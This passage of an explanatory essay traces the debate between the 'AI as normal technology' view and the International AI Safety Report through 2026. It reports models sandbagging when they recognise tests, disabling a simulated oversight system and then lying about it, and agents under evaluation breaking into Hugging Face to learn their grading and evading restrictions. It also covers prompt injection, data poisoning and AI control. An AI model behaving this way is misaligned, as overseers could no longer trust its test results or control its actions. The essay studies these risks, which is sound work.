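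The two strategies conflict in places, as the essay acknowledges. Open models spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but they could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models "cautiously" for now and being ready to change course. That is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty if warning signs come early enough, but a government can't withdraw models that developers have already released.

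### A model that behaves well only when tested

Suppose that a new model passes every safety test, but only because it can recognise when someone is testing it.

Bengio and the writing group recommend no policies, but their analysis favours starting work before anyone has found such a model in real-world use. They argue that if progress is extremely rapid and deceptive alignment is common, a government that waits for clear evidence may not have enough time to do the research and build the institutions it needs. They particularly value evidence from independent evaluators, since companies have a financial interest in the results of their own tests. A policymaker who followed this reasoning would fund outside testing and research on detecting deception now, while recognising that the risk might never materialise.

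Narayanan and Kapoor would support much of the same research. They would put more effort into protections that don't depend on the model being honest, such as financial controls, secure infrastructure and human approval for important decisions. They would also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few licensed developers.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a deceptive model would defeat the gradual testing they rely on. The clumsy paperclip robot fails early, but a model that knows when people are watching passes each stage, and people trust it with more because of its good record. This is no longer only hypothetical, since Bengio and colleagues reported in the 2026 edition that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Downstream defences are a better answer than gradual testing because they would still work against a dishonest model. But most of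 them were designed to stop human attackers, and the essay gives little reason to think they would hold against something far more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly reject the idea that such a system is coming.

The best reply to the report is that its argument about timing depends on progress being rapid and deception being common, and the writers had little evidence about the second. If either condition is false, early restrictions would have serious downsides and achieve little. They might also make deception harder to find, because only researchers at the few permitted companies would have full access to the most advanced models. This is a strong objection to restrictions, but not to early research or independent testing.

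Open weights make the problem worse because a developer could compare a model with existing tools, find no added risk, and release weights that nobody can withdraw. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly warns that a comparison at the time of release can't show how much harm a model will do later. Narayanan and Kapoor count the sudden release of a powerful open model among the shocks that society should prepare for. By their own reasoning, governments should start building defences well before they know whether deceptive models are common.

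### Whether experts will agree

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that even with more research, consensus among experts about AI risks is "unlikely", because the two camps differ in their basic view of the technology and in what they accept as evidence. This doesn't contradict the hope that Narayanan and the other contributors had expressed in the full report, which was to help the international community "move towards greater consensus".

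The essay still calls for more research funding, including for evidence synthesis and for adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree carry out a study together. The International AI Safety Report would have been an obvious example, since it is an evidence synthesis by people who disagree. None of the essay's notes cites it, although two cite the 2024 paper on open models.

Kapoor discussed the report with Ali in February 2025, speaking for himself and not for Narayanan. He valued it for showing a global consensus on AI safety risks among experts with "wildly different opinions". This sounds more optimistic than the essay he published with Narayanan two months later, though experts can agree that a risk deserves study without agreeing on its size. He also thought "even laying out where experts disagree is quite helpful", because areas of disagreement often need more research.

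Kapoor was less happy with the wider debate, which he thought had shifted from evidence to speculation about existential risk. At the Paris summit that month, US Vice President JD Vance had urged governments to focus on the opportunities of AI, and Kapoor saw this partly as a reaction to the idea that making AI safer meant shutting it down. But he warned that if governments openly disavowed safety, companies would take greater risks with their products.

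## Late 2025 and 2026: the second report and Narayanan's later position

### Stronger evidence and the same disagreement

By late 2025, researchers had tested several dangers that the first full report could describe only in theory. The First Key Update reported that AI had improved at mathematics, coding and autonomous work and was becoming harder to oversee. The Second Key Update showed how often attackers could still get past AI safeguards.

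Bengio and colleagues describe a study that invited the public to try prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model input designed to get round its safeguards. Participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks. Developers reported that such attacks were becoming slightly less successful, but an attacker with ten tries still got through about half the time. In another study, as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data made it misbehave whenever it received a particular prompt, and larger models were no safer. Both studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society should not rely on the model itself as its main defence, though they are not evidence that AI systems will escape control, because the attackers were human.

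Bengio and colleagues published the second full report in February 2026. In discussing cyberattacks, they cite a competition in which an AI agent, a system that acts with little human oversight, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

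The report measures autonomy by the length of the tasks that agents can finish, counted in the time a person would need. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At the end of 2025, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

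The most important new evidence on loss of control concerned how models behave in tests. In one evaluation, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model questions about dangerous subjects and told it that a high score might lead to the removal of some of its abilities. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this was a test and the question of whether to "purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed". One sample doesn't show how often this happens, but in other experiments models did score lower than usual when told that high scores would restrict their use. In another study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done.

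Researchers produced most of these results in artificial settings, sometimes with instructions that invited bad behaviour. The writers acknowledge this and add that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The results still make safety tests harder to trust.

The 2026 report defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Experts were still divided, and some considered outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible. The sceptics argue either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The second argument resembles the one Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2025, although the report doesn't attribute it to anyone by name.

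The second report also breaks the disagreement into three conditions. A catastrophe would require a system with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against people, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. This is more useful than a range from "implausible" to "likely" because experts can identify which condition they disagree about. According to the report, the systems of the time lacked the abilities, and evidence about the future was still insufficient.

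The new edition includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. However, the forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and the section on loss of control still gives no probability. A separate section covers societal resilience, including stronger infrastructure and institutions able to respond to new threats. This is close to what Narayanan recommends, though Kapoor was again among the writers.

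Bengio was blunter at the launch. "There were a number of concerns that were only theoretical until this year," he said in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the AI news site Transformer, mentioning early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. He also thought that AI was improving much faster than the methods for managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He said "I really don't know" when asked whether researchers would solve alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, before AI transforms society.

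### Agreement with people who expect much faster change

Narayanan spent part of 2025 looking for policies that people could support without agreeing about the future of AI. That July, *Science* published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, led by Rishi Bommasani, another of the safety report's writers. Narayanan was a co-author, as were Alondra Nelson, Gaël Varoquaux, Percy Liang and Dawn Song, all of whom have also been senior advisers to the report. The article recommends that governments encourage companies to test models before release, require more openness about safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Its main idea is that policy should produce evidence as well as follow it. This is a practical response to the evidence dilemma, since a government that requires disclosure now will know more when it has to make harder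 decisions.

Narayanan disagreed more fundamentally with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and soon becomes far more capable than people. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) included a section in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

Two months later the two sides published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly a system that could do almost everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should be able to see what is happening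 inside AI companies. They also thought a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would be bad.

They still disagreed about how likely such a system was in the near future and how quickly the world would change if companies built one. The agreement was partly conditional, because Narayanan could accept that strong AGI would be abnormal while doubting that it was close. But by agreeing, he committed himself to a fairly specific list of things worth doing whether or not it was close.

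### The keynote on recursive self-improvement

Narayanan made the condition explicit in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that the normal technology framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example of a discontinuity was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which do the same in turn. He said people should take this possibility seriously, though he wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it".

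One reason is that the term covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a model suggests many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps those that work, which Narayanan compared to software that has existed for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into improving it. He expected the first kind to bring gains in speed and efficiency, which are easy to check. He thought creativity, which is hard even to measure, would take much longer. He called his explanations hypotheses that needed testing.

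He also objected to the assumption that self-improvement would automatically lead to humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of the four implies any of the others. A new drug, for example, may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of patients, and a more capable model can't run those trials inside a computer.

Narayanan's evidence for slow economic change came from his own group's work on reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task. A business can use the first agent on the tasks it handles well, but the second is nearly useless for unsupervised work. Standard tests give both the same score. His team measured consistency, robustness to small changes, the ability to recognise mistakes, and how much damage a failure causes.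 Over about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

This is good evidence about why businesses have been slow to hand work to AI, but much weaker evidence about loss of control. An agent that fails often does a job poorly, but one that attacks computers can try again after each failure, and thousands of copies can try at once.

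Near the end, Narayanan made the argument most relevant to existential risk. He said that people owe most of their abilities to learning and tools, and that someone from the ancient world would regard us as superintelligent. AI adds to those tools, so the relevant contest is between people using AI and AI acting alone, which he thinks people can win. He objected to thought experiments in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people, but that treat alignment as the only question. In his view, that world would already be a catastrophe for dignity and democracy, and people who accept it as inevitable and hope that alignment will save them are "against safety, not for safety".

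Narayanan is right that a society can choose not to give AI that much authority, but it may not, and he said himself that this would take hard political work. According to the 2026 safety report, companies and governments may instead deploy AI in sensitive places with weaker safeguards because they expect an advantage from doing so first.

In October he presented the normal technology view on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, in an episode titled *Intelligence Isn’t Power*. Klein (2026) introduced the disagreement as being about whether AI is comparable to electricity and the internet or is "something more like an alien mind". The title fits Narayanan's keynote argument that a system's effects depend on the tools and authority people give it as well as on its intelligence.

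### His response to the agents that escaped

Between the keynote and the podcast, Narayanan had to account for evidence from real incidents as well as laboratory exercises. Hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or had attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

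Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, an essay of more than 13,000 words. Many AI safety researchers saw the incidents as a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning, while security professionals mostly blamed careless companies. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the security professionals on the immediate cause, because known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they warned that those methods would not be enough for more capable agents without much more investment.

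Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind methods from AI control, which tries to stop an agent from doing damage even if its goals are bad. For instance, a company might restrict an agent's internet access and monitor what it does. They want research on better controls, tools that make existing controls easy to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They also want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to achieve more than one spent on alignment.

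Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify each way it could cause serious harm and build defences against it. They put cyberattacks first because agents can carry them out without human help, and they think agents may soon give attackers the advantage over defenders. This approach gives governments something definite to do, but it offers less protection against dangers nobody has thought of, which are what many people who fear superintelligent AI worry about most.

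The essay also lists mistakes in the original argument. Kapoor and Narayanan had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before any customer uses it. They had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They had also underplayed how uneven AI's progress is, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in particular areas such as hacking.

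### Resilience and the new research organisation

In November Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani announced a nonprofit called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) places STABL between two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle to rapid change, and includes many of the AI industry's chief executives and some of its harshest critics. The second sees the obstacles clearly but often wants to keep existing institutions as they are. STABL's founders expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to slow the effects, and they want to reform those institutions so that people get the benefits.

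On risk, they favour "a broad portfolio of defenses", with alignment as only one part. They consider resilience the most neglected part and want to make it central. As in 2025, their reasoning is partly that highly capable models will probably remain widely available.

STABL also plans to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In a project that Narayanan had described in Seoul, researchers give agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that other researchers have solved but not yet published, so the agents can't copy an answer from the internet. The people who worked on the problem then judge the result. In the first round, they clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is a useful check on claims that AI can already replace researchers, but it only covers the models tested. It also doesn't show how much AI could speed up AI research by doing the parts that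 are easy to verify while people do the rest.

### Which of his claims changed

The clearest change concerns companies. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no organisation would trust an AI system with important work until it had proved itself on smaller tasks. But in the 2026 incidents, the agents caused harm during testing, before that safeguard was supposed to apply. Kapoor and Narayanan no longer assume that ordinary caution will be enough, so they now want liability and standards for how companies are run. They have also raised their estimate of how fast dangerous abilities can appear in a single field.

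His positions on recursive self-improvement and deception changed mostly in emphasis. By 2026 he was saying that recursive self-improvement could make his framework wrong, and he was helping to build tests for it. He still did not expect it to put everyone out of work or produce superintelligence by itself. The 2025 essay had called deception an engineering problem. He and Kapoor still treat it roughly that way, but they now stress that the engineering is unfinished and that companies have neglected it.

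Narayanan still expects AI to transform the economy over decades, and he still prefers resilience to keeping AI in a few hands. He and Kapoor don't list the 2024 argument against extinction probabilities among their errors, and they don't need to. The incidents are a reason to worry more about uncontrolled agents, but they don't provide a way to calculate the chance that such agents will kill everyone.

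Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis" that warning signs appear well before a disaster. The agents were still far from causing serious harm, were bad at covering their tracks, and provoked a fierce public reaction. This argument is partly convincing, since the incidents did warn companies and governments. But the agents that people catch are likely to be the clumsy ones, so their clumsiness is weak evidence about any that went unnoticed. Early warnings also help only if companies act on them, and Narayanan has said he previously expected too much of companies.
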